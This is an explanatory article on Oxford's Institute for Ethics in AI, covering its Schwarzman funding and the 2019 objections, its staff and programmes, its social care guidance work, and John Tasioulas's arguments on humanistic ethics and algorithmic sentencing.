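# Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI under John Tasioulas

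## What is the Institute, who paid for it and who has led it?

The Institute for Ethics in AI is a research institute in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The university announced it in June 2019, together with a large gift from the American financier Stephen Schwarzman, and launched it in February 2021. John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, directed it from October 2020 to September 2025. Edward Harcourt, another Oxford philosopher, has led it since.

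The Institute studies AI ethics, the moral questions that arise when people build and use artificial intelligence, such as how face recognition affects privacy and which decisions people rather than programs should make. AI governance is the body of laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Until 2024, Oxford had a separate centre for studying existential risks, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). *About the Institute* includes safety and governance in AI ethics. It describes research across philosophy, law, social science and computer science, which the staff want to bring to government and business, and software that they write themselves.

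### One institute in a £185 million building

The Institute began as part of a much larger plan. Oxford had discussed a shared building for its humanities faculties for over a decade before anyone paid for it. Louise Richardson, then Vice-Chancellor (the head of the university), took the idea to Schwarzman, the chairman and co-founder of the private equity firm Blackstone. She told the BBC that she "pitched it to him", in remarks reprinted in Computer Weekly's *Oxford University accepts £150m for artificial intelligence research*. *Oxford to receive £150 million donation*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, reported that she approached him about eighteen months before the announcement and that he came back with a more ambitious scheme than hers.

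He explained that he had met founders of AI companies on trips to China and had come to think that AI would change the world within ten or fifteen years, partly for the worse. The Associated Press' *Blackstone CEO donates $189 million to Oxford University for ethics, AI studies* (2019) quoted an interview in which he compared AI to the internet. He said computer scientists had launched the internet because they found it "cool" and had forgotten the negatives, such as cyberbullying. He thought Oxford's philosophers could supply what the scientists lacked. The year before, he had given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $350 million for a new college of computing.

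According to the University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*, the £150 million it received is for a whole humanities centre, with new academic posts and scholarships to follow, although headlines from June 2019 can give the impression that the money was all for AI ethics. The Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities (the Schwarzman Centre) brings together a library and seven faculties, from English and history to music and theology. It also has a 500-seat concert hall, a 250-seat theatre, a cinema and a museum of historic instruments. The Institute shares the building with these and with the Oxford Internet Institute, an older department that studies digital technology and society.

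Schwarzman gave another £25 million in March 2022, when the city council approved the building. The University of Oxford announced at the time that this brought his total to £175 million. The total had reached £185 million when the university unveiled the finished centre, according to its *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre Opens* (2025). The Institute's share is not public; neither the 2019 announcement nor the Schwarzman Centre's own account of the £185 million gives a separate figure for it. The total is a poor guide to the size of the Institute, which had a core team of eight academics and four doctoral students in March 2022, nearly three years after the original gift.

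By then the Institute had been open for a year, though it did not yet have its building. It launched online on 16 February 2021, during the pandemic, with a panel discussion on AI and democratic culture. Richardson introduced the event and Tasioulas chaired it. The speakers were the political philosophers Joshua Cohen, of Apple University, and Hélène Landemore, of Yale, and the Oxford computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. According to the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI*, more than 1,300 people watched. The university unveiled the Schwarzman Centre on 30 September 2025 and opened it to academics on 13 October, and the Institute moved in that autumn.

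### The comparison with medical ethics

Since the first announcement, Oxford has argued that AI needs philosophers now as medical ethics did a generation ago, when they helped to shape that field. The dates given for this precedent are loose, since the university placed it "30 years ago" in 2019 and the Institute now says forty. But the analogy draws on a specific British case, which Shadbolt had named before the gift became public.

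Shadbolt is the principal of Jesus College, Oxford, and co-founded the Open Data Institute with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. The Institute for Ethics in AI calls him its "founding architect" but does not say which parts of the design were his. In a 2018 interview with Computer Weekly, he argued that Britain could lead the world in AI ethics and suggested a "Warnock commission" for privacy and data. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the government's inquiry into IVF and embryo research in the early 1980s, a technology that the law had not foreseen and about which the public disagreed deeply. Her committee recommended limits and a licensing body. Parliament created the body in 1990, and embryo research continued in Britain under its supervision.

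That last step was what attracted Shadbolt. He said that if Britain could build regulators that balanced the competing interests in data, as it had done for embryology, it would have a credible case as a place for innovation. The argument was partly about national advantage, because turning good ethics into trusted rules lets the work continue.

The precedent supports a somewhat narrower conclusion than the slogan. Warnock had a commission from the government, and Parliament enacted her committee's proposals. A university institute has neither kind of backing. Embryo research also took place in a fairly small number of clinics and laboratories that a British authority could license, whereas the companies that build the leading AI systems are mostly in other countries. Philosophers can still plausibly improve the reasoning that reaches lawmakers, which is roughly how Tasioulas put it when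 he took the job.

In *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI* (Pickles, 2020), Tasioulas said that bioethics was a good example of what ethics can do and "also a cautionary tale". His caution was about depth. The best people in bioethics had drawn on serious moral and political philosophy, he said, while much of AI ethics was "a rehash of the language of corporate governance". He also complained that philosophers had helped to write government reports on censorship, IVF and gambling, but none had taken part in a recent House of Lords report on AI. When philosophers are left out, he argued, people treat existing law as the measure of what is acceptable and forget that the law itself can be questioned. He thought citizens and legislators should decide AI policy, and that experts could improve the debate beforehand.

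### The objections of 2019

In September 2019, within three months of the gift, a group of academics, students, councillors and local organisations published an open letter opposing it. Cherwell initially counted forty-two signatories. The Yale Daily News, which followed the story because Schwarzman is a Yale graduate and donor, soon counted ninety-four, including twenty-three members of Oxford's faculty. Cherwell's *‘Oxford Against Schwarzman’ anticipates billionaire’s arrival with new call to action* (2019) reported that the number had passed a hundred by mid-November.

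They objected first to the source of the money, writing that the Schwarzman Centre would rest on "the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". They cited Blackstone's rental housing business, which a United Nations special rapporteur had accused of harming the right to adequate housing. They also cited tax avoidance by a health-care company Blackstone had bought, and Blackstone's alleged part in deforestation in the Amazon. Danny Dorling, an Oxford professor of geography, thought that accepting the money amounted to approving of how Blackstone had made it. Blackstone called the accusations "blatantly wrong and irresponsible". It had answered the rapporteur with a list of what it called factual errors, and denied having any stake in the Amazonian highway at the centre of the deforestation charge.

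The second complaint was about procedure. *Too Close for Comfort* (Jacob, 2019), an article in the Oxford student magazine The Isis, gives the fullest account of it. Jacob belonged to one of the groups that had signed the letter, so he was a party to the dispute, but he also obtained the university's answers. The university had announced the gift three days before the end of the academic year and consulted faculty members only afterwards. A non-disclosure agreement covered the negotiations. The university refused requests for the findings of the committee that had vetted Schwarzman, saying that publication would "deter prospective donors" and put Oxford at a disadvantage to its competitors.

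The signatories asked for those findings and for an elected body to review future donations. One signatory group, Common Ground, wanted the university to turn down the money.

Oxford replied that its Committee to Review Donations had approved Schwarzman after checks on "ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues", and that it had needed confidentiality until both sides had signed. Richardson defended the gift, asking, "Do you really think we should turn down the biggest gift in modern times?" When the BBC asked about Schwarzman's support for Donald Trump, she said that a university delights in different political perspectives. She also said that Oxford had to raise money on this scale to compete with American universities that had many times its endowment.

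This answers the charge that nobody had looked into the donor, but not the request for reasons. The second complaint seems harder to dismiss, because it holds whichever side is right about Blackstone. The Institute's work includes asking powerful organisations to explain their decisions, so it is awkward that the reasons for accepting its own founding gift have not been published.

Critics at the time also worried about private money in AI ethics generally. They used the term "ethics-washing" for companies' funding of ethics research to look responsible and delay regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this criticism at a conference covered in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*. Magnus Rattray, who directed the University of Manchester's Data Science Institute, agreed with him there and said it would be better for technology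 companies to pay tax and governments to fund such centres. The charge only partly fits Oxford's case, because Schwarzman runs an investment firm rather than an AI laboratory, though a firm managing more than $500 billion has some interest in most kinds of government regulation.

The Institute's independence has ordinary academic protections, which are probably worth a good deal. The university told Cherwell that its policies forbid gifts to influence "academic freedom or content", and that this gift was no exception. According to the advertisement for the first director, PhilJobs' *Ethics in AI Institute Director*, the director reports to the chair of the university's Philosophy Faculty Board and deals with a separate Advisory Council. The same advertisement asked for someone willing to help with fundraising, so the search for donors did not end with Schwarzman. But outsiders cannot read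 the gift agreement to check whether it gives the donor any say over posts or programmes. The critics of 2019 had no research to point to, since the Institute had yet to produce any. This year, the Schwarzman Centre's cultural director, John Fulljames, described the donor as "engaged" through the years of construction, in an Agence France-Presse report published as The Standard's *New Oxford academic centre symbolises UKs big donor era*, but his remark was about the building and tells us little about the philosophy done there.

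### Tasioulas and Harcourt

Applications for the post of director closed in January 2020, and the university chose John Tasioulas, a philosopher of law. Tasioulas, a Greek-Australian born in 1964, studied law and philosophy at the University of Melbourne. He came to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and wrote a doctorate on moral relativism under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He lectured in jurisprudence at Glasgow, taught philosophy at Oxford from 1998 to 2010, and then held chairs at University College London and King's College London. The University of Oxford's *John Tasioulas* summarises his career.

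His reputation rested mainly on his work on human rights. Some philosophers define these rights by their political role, for instance as standards whose violation can justify intervention by other states. Tasioulas defends the older view that they are moral rights all people have simply because they are human, and he grounds them in both human dignity and a range of human interests. He has also advised the World Bank on human rights. He carried this interest over to Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI*, a Faculty of Philosophy web page from his time there, describes human rights and democracy as the two foundations of the Institute's work.

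Tasioulas had experience of starting something new from King's, where he was the first holder of his chair and directed a new centre for politics, philosophy and law. He told Pickles that the hard part was getting people from different disciplines to talk productively, because the same word can mean different things in each. At Oxford he most wanted to build a culture of serious debate about AI ethics that people from any field could join, and to hold events where members of the public felt free to argue.

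Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Tasioulas had resigned as director that September, during a university investigation into harassment allegations, which he denies. In a statement that Cherwell carried the same month, the university said it could not comment on individual cases.

Harcourt became interim director for twelve months, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director of the Institute*. He had been a fellow of Oxford's Keble College since 2005 and chaired the Board of the Faculty of Philosophy from 2014 to 2018. The Institute's director reports to the chair of that board. From 2018 to 2022 he was director of research, strategy and innovation at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body, where he helped to develop its programme on responsible AI. His research lies between ethics and the philosophy of mind,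 with side interests in Wittgenstein, child development and mental illness. On AI, he asks how human values enter the design of these systems and what thinking about machines can reveal about people. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026), he took up the old charge of ethics-washing. He argued that exposing hollow ethical labels is not enough, since criticism of AI can itself become a way for people to hide their own responsibility for the values that AI systems embody.

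He signed that comment, in March 2026, as interim director. The University of Oxford's *Professor Edward Harcourt*, a profile from that summer, lists him as "Director", as does the August version of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team*. The Institute does not seem to have announced a permanent appointment, and its *Vacancies* page that August advertised only two jobs, both for communications officers. The new title could reflect a permanent post, an extension of the first term or just a simplified web page. If the twelve months began when Tasioulas left, they ended in the autumn of 2026.

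## Who works at the Institute and advises it, and what do they do?

Oxford announced the Institute's first academic team in September 2020, describing it as seven philosophers. Tasioulas was the director. Under him were two associate professors of philosophy, Carissa Véliz, who worked on privacy and was already at Oxford, and Milo Phillips-Brown, who held a fellowship in ethics and technology at MIT. Carina Prunkl, from FHI, and Ted Lechterman, a political philosopher from the Hertie School in Berlin, took the two postdoctoral posts. The other two members were doctoral students who had yet to start. *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*, a notice from TORCH, the university's humanities research centre, does not name them.

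Véliz was the only one of these five still on the Institute for Ethics in AI's team page in August 2026. By then the Institute had sixteen academics and researchers and eight doctoral scholars, about twice as many of each as in March 2022. Philosophers make up roughly half of the staff and now work with lawyers, a sociologist and a computer scientist. Only three of the doctoral scholars study philosophy, while three study computer science, one studies law and one studies population health.

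### The academics and their subjects

Véliz is best known for *Privacy Is Power* (2020), a book on why privacy matters to democracy and freedom. In 2026 the Institute announced her new book on prediction, *Prophecy*, along with a TED talk in which she warns about the power that prediction gives.

Ignacio Cofone, the Professor of Law and Regulation of AI, studies how the law should deal with AI harms such as humiliation or lost privacy, which involve neither financial loss nor physical injury. Ekaterina Hertog holds a joint post with the Oxford Internet Institute and combines the sociology of digital technology with the sociology of the family. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher, investigates the cognitive capacities of AI systems and their limits. Among the younger researchers, Federica Fedorczyk works on AI in criminal justice, and David Storrs-Fox studies who is responsible when people and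 AI agents act as a group.

Shadbolt led the original proposal for the Institute and chaired its steering group. He is now its Distinguished Senior Scientist and Head of Human Centred AI, and sits on the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister. Caroline Green, the Director of Research, specialises in human rights in health and social care and runs two of the projects described below. Philipp Koralus, who works on reason and agency, directs the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab).

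Some web pages also name Vincent Conitzer as Head of Technical AI Engagement. Conitzer is a computer scientist who applies game theory to AI and, according to the University of Oxford's *Newly appointed Head of Technical AI Engagement joins Oxford University's Institute*, works on how machines might make moral decisions. *Vincent Conitzer*, an undated profile from Carnegie Mellon University, his main employer, still gives him the Oxford title. But the Institute's August 2026 list includes neither him nor anyone else in that role. He has probably left the role, although neither university seems to have announced his departure.

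The doctoral scholars take their degrees in ordinary Oxford departments, and the Institute offers scholarships, visiting fellowships and a student essay prize named after the philosopher Bernard Williams. In 2026 it launched the Oxford Executive Programme in Ethical AI Leadership, a residential course for fee-paying senior leaders. It also supports a programme for technology leaders that the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, runs with an AI university in Abu Dhabi.

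### The Advisory Council

The Institute's Advisory Council first met on 28 October 2021, eight months after the Institute opened. The University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI launches Advisory Council and website* named eight members. Claire Craig was Provost of The Queen's College, Oxford, and a former director of the Government Office for Science, and Charles Godfray was director of the Oxford Martin School. Onora O'Neill is a philosopher and former president of the British Academy. Michael Ignatieff was then head of the Central European University, and Yi Zeng worked on AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. Beeban Kidron, a film-maker and member of the House of Lords, campaigns for children's rights online. Anand Rao led AI work at the consulting and accounting firm PwC in the United States, and Fernanda Viégas was a principal scientist at Google.

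These were their posts in 2021, and the membership may have changed since. The council's job is to "advise, guide and inform" the Institute, and it still meets twice a year, according to the Institute's *Members of the Advisory Council*. That remit gives it no power to appoint staff, direct money or stop a project, so any influence its industry members have must come through persuasion. Besides advising the Institute, Kidron hosted a workshop for it at Westminster in May 2025, where participants looked for collective solutions to the copyright dispute between artists and AI companies.

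### The Accelerator Fellowship Programme

That workshop was part of the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, the Institute's scheme for applied projects by people from outside Oxford. The University of Oxford (2025) announced it in March 2025 as a five-year programme led by Green. The Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation funds it, so the Institute's founding donor also supports the programme that brings the Institute's research to governments and companies.

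The programme opened with four people who were already prominent, and the Institute's *Revolutionising AI Ethics* introduced each with a topic. The topic for Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, was the practical use of ethical frameworks. For the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, it was prediction by AI and people's aversion to it. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, worked on bias in AI systems, and Yuval Shany, a former chair of the United Nations Human Rights Committee, worked on human rights in the digital world.

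The Institute now also selects fellows through an open competition. For 2026/27 it wanted three or four fellows, and it closed applications three days early because it had received so many. The Institute lists the terms in *Join us*. Applicants with a doctorate need at least two peer-reviewed publications and a research grant, while others need seven years' professional standing in a relevant field. A panel interviews the shortlist. Successful applicants receive £2,000 a month for six or twelve months, plus flights and visa costs, and can do much of the work remotely. They are not university employees and have no supervisor. Their projects must already be in development, with partners in view, and cannot be purely "blue-skies research".

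By October 2026 the programme had seven senior fellows and four Accelerator Fellows besides the original four, according to the Institute's *Meet Our Fellows*. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, works on digital democracy. Angela Oduor Lungati directs Ushahidi, a Kenyan organisation whose software gathers reports from the public, and is building a shared store for data from its projects around the world. Kit Green, a performer, uses theatre and digital art to explore the ethics of AI in therapy and elder care. Other fellows include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technology critic Marietje Schaake and a strategist from the American domestic workers' alliance.

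The results so far are mostly consultations, events and publications. *All Pages*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's index of the programme's site, records that Shany took the idea of an international AI bill of human rights to meetings in Oxford, Geneva, Harvard, Pretoria and London, then published a white paper. Buolamwini toured the world with the documentary *Coded Bias* and reported on American airport security's use of face recognition. Sunstein published *Imperfect Oracle*, a book on what AI can and cannot predict, in 2025. The BBC is a partner in a project on young people's trust in AI.

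It is hard to know how much of this the fellowship caused. Sunstein writes many books anyway, and Buolamwini had already campaigned on face recognition for years. The programme's rules also favour work that is well under way before the fellow applies, which makes the fellowship's effect harder to judge. Its effect seems clearer for Shany's consultations, because the Institute itself could convene people for them.

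### HAI Lab and the Cosmos Institute

Unlike the rest of the Institute, HAI Lab has members who are supposed to write software. Koralus founded the lab in 2024 to build what he calls a "philosophy-to-code pipeline", which turns philosophical ideas into open-source programs. The lab cites precedents such as the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning, which computer scientists later used to design software agents, including some for spacecraft.

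Koralus's own theory is a good candidate for this treatment. He calls it "erotetic", from the Greek for questioning, and holds that people reason by raising questions and looking for answers, sometimes too hastily. Suppose that a hand of cards contains either an ace and a queen or a king and a ten, and you learn that it contains an ace. Many people conclude that it must also contain a queen, but that does not follow, because the hand could hold a king, a ten and an ace. On Koralus's account, they have treated the first statement as a question about which pair is in the hand, and the ace as its answer.

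The lab is turning the theory into a Python package, according to *The Laboratory for Human-Centered AI (HAI Lab)*, an April 2026 entry in the Mapping the Arts and Humanities directory. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Philosophy to code* lists a related data set by Koralus and Vincent Wang-Maścianica for testing whether language models share people's mistakes in reasoning as well as their successes. It also lists a 2025 paper in which Koralus argues for AI agents that help people seek the truth for themselves, instead of centralised systems that persuade them. These are fairly normal academic outputs, and the list does not yet include a widely used product, which would be the real test of the pipeline.

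HAI Lab accepts technologists, academics and sometimes artists for periods from ninety days to a year or more, based on their record and a proposed project. A graduate degree is not always necessary. Members meet in a philosophy group called Being and Doing and an engineering studio called Making and Breaking. The lab pays them no salary, so they must find their own funding, such as a fellowship from the Cosmos Institute.

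Cosmos is an American non-profit that the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord founded to train "philosopher-builders". It funded the lab's founding and endowed Koralus's chair, the McCord Professorship of Philosophy and AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*. McCord also teaches at the lab, where he and Koralus ran a seminar in the summer term of 2026. Its visitors included co-founders of the AI companies Anthropic and Hugging Face (HAI Lab, *Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Grad Seminar*, 2026). Five of the nine researchers listed on the lab's page besides Koralus are Cosmos Fellows.

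A donor with this much presence could shape what a lab studies. Cosmos wants technology to serve "reason, decentralization, and human autonomy", and Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, pointed out in *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) that Oxford's press release echoed that language. The lab's mission statement includes the same three ideas. But Koralus published *Reason and Inquiry* in 2023, before the lab existed, so Cosmos seems to have found a philosopher who already shared at least its interest in reason. The lab also keeps admission separate from funding, and a Cosmos grant does not guarantee a place.

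The annual Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture is also a joint venture. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the first in late 2024, on "educability", his theory of what makes humans unique. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the second on 20 May 2026, on how people can keep control of their lives as AI spreads. Clark is also a Founding Fellow of Cosmos, according to the Cosmos Institute's *The 2026 Cosmos Lecture*. In 2020 Véliz had said that the Institute's research should be "completely independent from the pressures of Big Tech". A lecture by an AI executive is compatible with that promise, but it makes it more important that colleagues feel free to criticise his company. One of them criticised it two months after the lecture, as part of the Institute's work on social care.

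### From a roundtable to government guidance

Green organised a meeting on generative AI, which produces text or images on request, with Casson Consulting and the Digital Care Hub, which advises care providers on technology. Thirty organisations and individuals from adult social care met at Reuben College, Oxford, on 1 February 2024. Adult social care is help with daily life for people who need it because of disability, illness or age. Care workers were already using chatbots to draft care plans, with no official guidance. The Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) published the meeting's statement, which called for a shared framework by that autumn.

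The group grew to more than seventy organisations and individuals. Care workers, care providers, technology suppliers and people who receive care each had a working group that produced its own document. Researchers also interviewed care workers. Many had not used generative AI, mainly because they were unsure what their employers allowed. Others had used it for activity plans and letters, and it was especially popular with workers whose first language was not English. Some used it to check the symptoms of people in their care, which is riskier because a chatbot can confidently give false medical information.

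The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (2025), the project's white paper, explains how the group defined responsible use. They began with what people value in care, then asked what AI might add or damage. Starting from staff shortages would have made AI look like the answer before anyone had asked what good care is. They defined responsible use as use that "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach fundamental values of care". Those values include human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing.

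A definition this broad leaves hard cases open, and some came up when the group presented its work at a summit in Oxford on 27 March 2025. More than 150 people attended, and the care minister, Stephen Kinnock, sent a video message. *The AI in Social Care Summit 2025* (Rivers, 2025) describes a disagreement about personal data. Kate Hamblin, who directs a national research centre on care, argued that people cannot meaningfully consent when they do not know how an AI system uses their data. John Boyle, a consultant and co-author of the white paper, thought that people should share more data because personalised care depends on it. Both could appeal to the definition, since it covers Hamblin's concern with control as well as Boyle's with wellbeing. Peter Zein, who spoke from his own experience of receiving care, said that AI is fine "if you can talk or use your fingers", but that manufacturers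 forget people who cannot.

The guidance that came with the white paper is more practical. It has "I" statements that help people who receive or give care check whether a technology is being used responsibly, and "we" statements that care providers and technology companies can measure themselves against. Suppliers also wrote a pledge. A second summit followed in March 2026, and the project has since become a standing network, the AI Alliance in Care.

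By then Green had a new worry about how AI companies use the word "care". In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, Green (2026) took her examples from an OpenAI policy paper and from the constitution that Anthropic, Clark's company, wrote for its model Claude. She warned of "care-washing", in which a company talks about wellbeing and dignity while its products serve the company first. She also fears that if people accept that software can care, they will expect less of human care and governments will spend less on it. The Institute and FamTech.org, an American technology group for the care economy, are now drafting minimum standards for AI companies whose systems people use in caregiving.

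The British government took up the earlier work in September 2026. The Institute announced that the project's outputs "are part of the official government guidance for social care". More exactly, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) credits the project in its opening summary and links to the project's guidance. The department adds its own cautions, including that there is little evidence that generative AI can write truly personalised care plans, and that staff must check any plan it drafts.

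This is a real result for a project that began with thirty participants in a college, but it falls short of the white paper's call for "clear and enforceable guidelines" and a public body responsible for closing the gaps in regulation. In November 2026 the government issued further guidance, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), aimed mainly at local authorities. The guidance is non-statutory, so it places no new legal duty on councils.

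## What have Tasioulas and his colleagues argued about AI ethics and governance?

Tasioulas argues chiefly that AI ethics must draw on the whole range of human values, which no formula, opinion survey or existing law can replace. He had worked out much of this before he came to Oxford. *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which he wrote at King's, groups the moral questions under five headings whose initials spell FIRST: functionality, inherent significance, rights and responsibilities, side-effects and threats.

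### The five headings

For Tasioulas, an AI system is functional if it reliably achieves a worthwhile goal without wasting resources or violating moral norms. COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used to predict reoffending, failed the moral requirement. Its predictions were right about 70% of the time, but black offenders were twice as likely as white offenders to be wrongly rated high risk. Tasioulas adds that even an accurate prediction involves judging a person by how other people with similar characteristics behaved.

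Tasioulas thought others had neglected inherent significance, or whether it matters that a machine rather than a person does a job, even if the machine does it well. Sometimes this makes the machine the better choice. An elderly person who needs help with bathing may find a robot less embarrassing than a carer. But someone who applies for jobs for months without a human ever reading the applications may reasonably feel disrespected, even if the software chooses as well as a recruiter would.

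On rights and responsibilities, Tasioulas doubts that a machine built to serve our ends has moral rights. He accepts that it might have a limited legal personality, like a company's, but warns that manufacturers could use this to avoid responsibility. The side-effects he discusses include unemployment and the loss of skills, such as pilots' ability to cope in an emergency. The threats include sabotage, surveillance and damage to democracy, as well as takeover scenarios, about which he is more sceptical.

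Tasioulas wants people to answer ethical questions about AI at three levels, in law, in shared social morality and in their own conduct. He might, for example, think it wrong to use a sex robot and want society to disapprove of it, but still want it to be legal. He rejects the idea that researchers could find the answers by collecting popular opinions, which he says would turn ethics into "a branch of the public relations industry".

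### Against maximising preferences

Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) suspects that it is close to a default position among leading figures in AI. His main example is *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell's book on how to keep advanced AI under control. On Tasioulas's reading, Russell assumes that the right act is the one that best fulfils human preferences, which reduces ethics to prediction and optimisation. Tasioulas sees a similar habit in governments, which he thinks use wealth as a measurable stand-in for satisfied preferences and so neglect things that markets provide badly, such as access to justice.

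He thinks the objections to this view are fatal. If enough Romans enjoy watching lions eat a few Christians, adding up preferences could justify the spectacle, whatever rights the Christians have. Preferences may also rest on racism or false information, and people may want little because they have adapted to oppression. Ethics has to ask what we should prefer, so it cannot treat the preferences we have as the final measure of value.

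Tasioulas knows that some philosophers have repaired the theory to meet these objections, but he complains that Russell hardly acknowledges how contested it is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) partly supports him on how common the view is. It identifies four linked assumptions about preferences, one of which is that an AI system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. Most approaches to alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, rely on at least two of the four. But engineers who train a model on human ratings need not believe that satisfied preferences are all that matters morally. They may just not want to impose their own values on everyone else. Tasioulas's criticism is therefore stronger against the moral theory than against the engineering.

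He calls his alternative humanistic ethics, and its three features are pluralism, procedures and participation. Pluralism means that a good life has several ingredients, such as friendship, understanding and play, and so does morality, such as justice and charity. He denies that any single value underlies all the others. He thinks even human rights do not, because AI's damage to the environment matters for more than human interests, and mercy matters although nobody has a right to it. He also thinks that we often cannot rank values on a single scale. A person might be better suited to teaching than to surgery and still have no single best career, only several that are no worse than each other. If many public decisions are like this, a program cannot calculate the best option, because there isn't one.

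Tasioulas's point about procedures is that we rightly care how someone reaches a decision as well as what they decide. How much we care depends on the case. A cancer patient mostly wants the most accurate diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine, but Tasioulas thinks a person facing prison has reason to want more than accuracy.

Participation rests on the idea that living well is something people do. If a government put a happiness drug in the water supply, people would be content but would not have achieved anything. For the same reason, Tasioulas doubts that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could make up for the loss of work unless people found other activities that were as fulfilling. He still wants AI to take over dangerous and repetitive work. He applies the same idea to politics, where taking part in decisions affirms that citizens are free and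 equal. He was troubled by a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI.

Tasioulas has kept to this position. In St George's House's *The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture* (2023), he warned that AI methods hollow out ethics when scientists apply them to it. He had already compared AI scientists to Plato's cobblers and shipbuilders, who overestimated the reach of their expertise. He referred to these craftsmen again in the title of *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders* (2025), where he restated the three features.

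### A program that sentences as well as a judge

Suppose a court convicts a man of burglary and a program sentences him to eighteen months, the same sentence a careful judge would have given, but more cheaply and quickly. Has the man lost anything? Tasioulas answers this most fully in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), which is mainly about appeal judges, though most of the argument also applies to sentencing.

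Tasioulas opens with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. One treats slaves, prescribing by trial and error and explaining nothing, while the other treats free citizens, listens to them and prescribes only with their consent. The second doctor respects his patients' ability to reason, and Tasioulas thinks courts owe people the same respect. On his account, the rule of law mainly serves "rational autonomy", the capacity to step back from our desires, weigh the reasons for and against an act, and decide.

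The burglar may therefore not get the right kind of explanation. The company that made the program might keep its workings secret, or they might be too technical for him to follow. Even a clear account might not justify the sentence. For example, one program learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture, so it could give correct answers for a bad reason. A program might also give good legal reasons that had no influence on its decision, and Tasioulas compares such reasons to fool's gold. This worry has become the most important of these now that language models can write a fluent judgment on request.

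He also loses someone who is answerable for the decision. A judge decides his case and must answer for the result. The people who designed and adopted the program are responsible for the whole system, but none of them decided that this man should go to prison for eighteen months. The third loss is what Tasioulas calls reciprocity. In a trial, the man puts his case to another person who can recognise him as a reasoning being and is subject to the same law.

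Tasioulas had already named another loss, the chance of mercy. The law often permits a range of sentences, and a judge who believes an offender has repented can choose a lenient one. He describes this as a kind of gift from one person to another, so on his view a program that subtracted three months for remorse would not be giving one.

Tasioulas accepts that better decisions might outweigh these losses, and he wants people to judge each proposal separately rather than bar courts from ever using such programs. The concession matters because judges vary a great deal, and knowing who is answerable may be little comfort to someone whom a strict judge turns away. He cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, even though officials assigned the cases at random.

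In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, Thomsen (2020) turns this into a direct argument for automation. He argues that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence, and that a well-designed program would come closer than human judges, who are biased and weigh many factors badly. Other things being equal, then, we ought to use the program. Thomsen would not train it on past cases, because he thinks courts have punished people too harshly. Programmers would instead write its rules from a theory of just sentencing, and judges would still enter information such as whether there were mitigating circumstances. Such a program could show the burglar the real reasons for the sentence, which answers much of Tasioulas's first worry but not the ones about answerability and reciprocity. Thomsen also worries that politicians who gain votes by being tough on crime might misuse the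 program, so he thinks perhaps we should not try it.

When the program is only as accurate as the judge, Tasioulas seems to have the better argument, since the program's only advantages are cost and speed. His case weakens as the program becomes fairer than the judge, because an extra year in prison is a lot to accept in exchange for a human decision. Some offenders might still accept it. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know that a human might make more mistakes, though she disagrees with them. Her remark is anecdotal, but it is some evidence of what the people being sentenced want.

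Kristina Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, raises a different difficulty in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*. Juries give no reasons, yet the public accepts them, so she suggests that people may object less to AI's lack of explanation than to the absence of any human and moral framework. She also thinks that AI might compare better with human judges where politics has influenced the courts. She is more immediately concerned about tools that only assist judges. In China, a platform called Phoenix drafts judgments for judges to review and sign, and courts have reportedly used it in more than 15,000 cases. A human judge is formally answerable for each judgment but may have done little of the reasoning.

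### Human rights and the law

Tasioulas's account of human rights explains why he would not leave such questions to existing law. He grounds these rights partly in human interests, but he argues in *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015) that an interest gives rise to a right only if, together with dignity, it is weighty enough in the case of every human being to place duties on others. Everyone has an interest in friendship, for example, but it does not follow that anyone has a duty to be your friend.

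In *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law* (2019), Tasioulas argues that these moral rights come before the law, and that international human rights law exists to give effect to them where law is a suitable way of doing so. He thinks human rights law has gone wrong by treating mere interests and values as rights, and by leaving too much to legislation and the courts.

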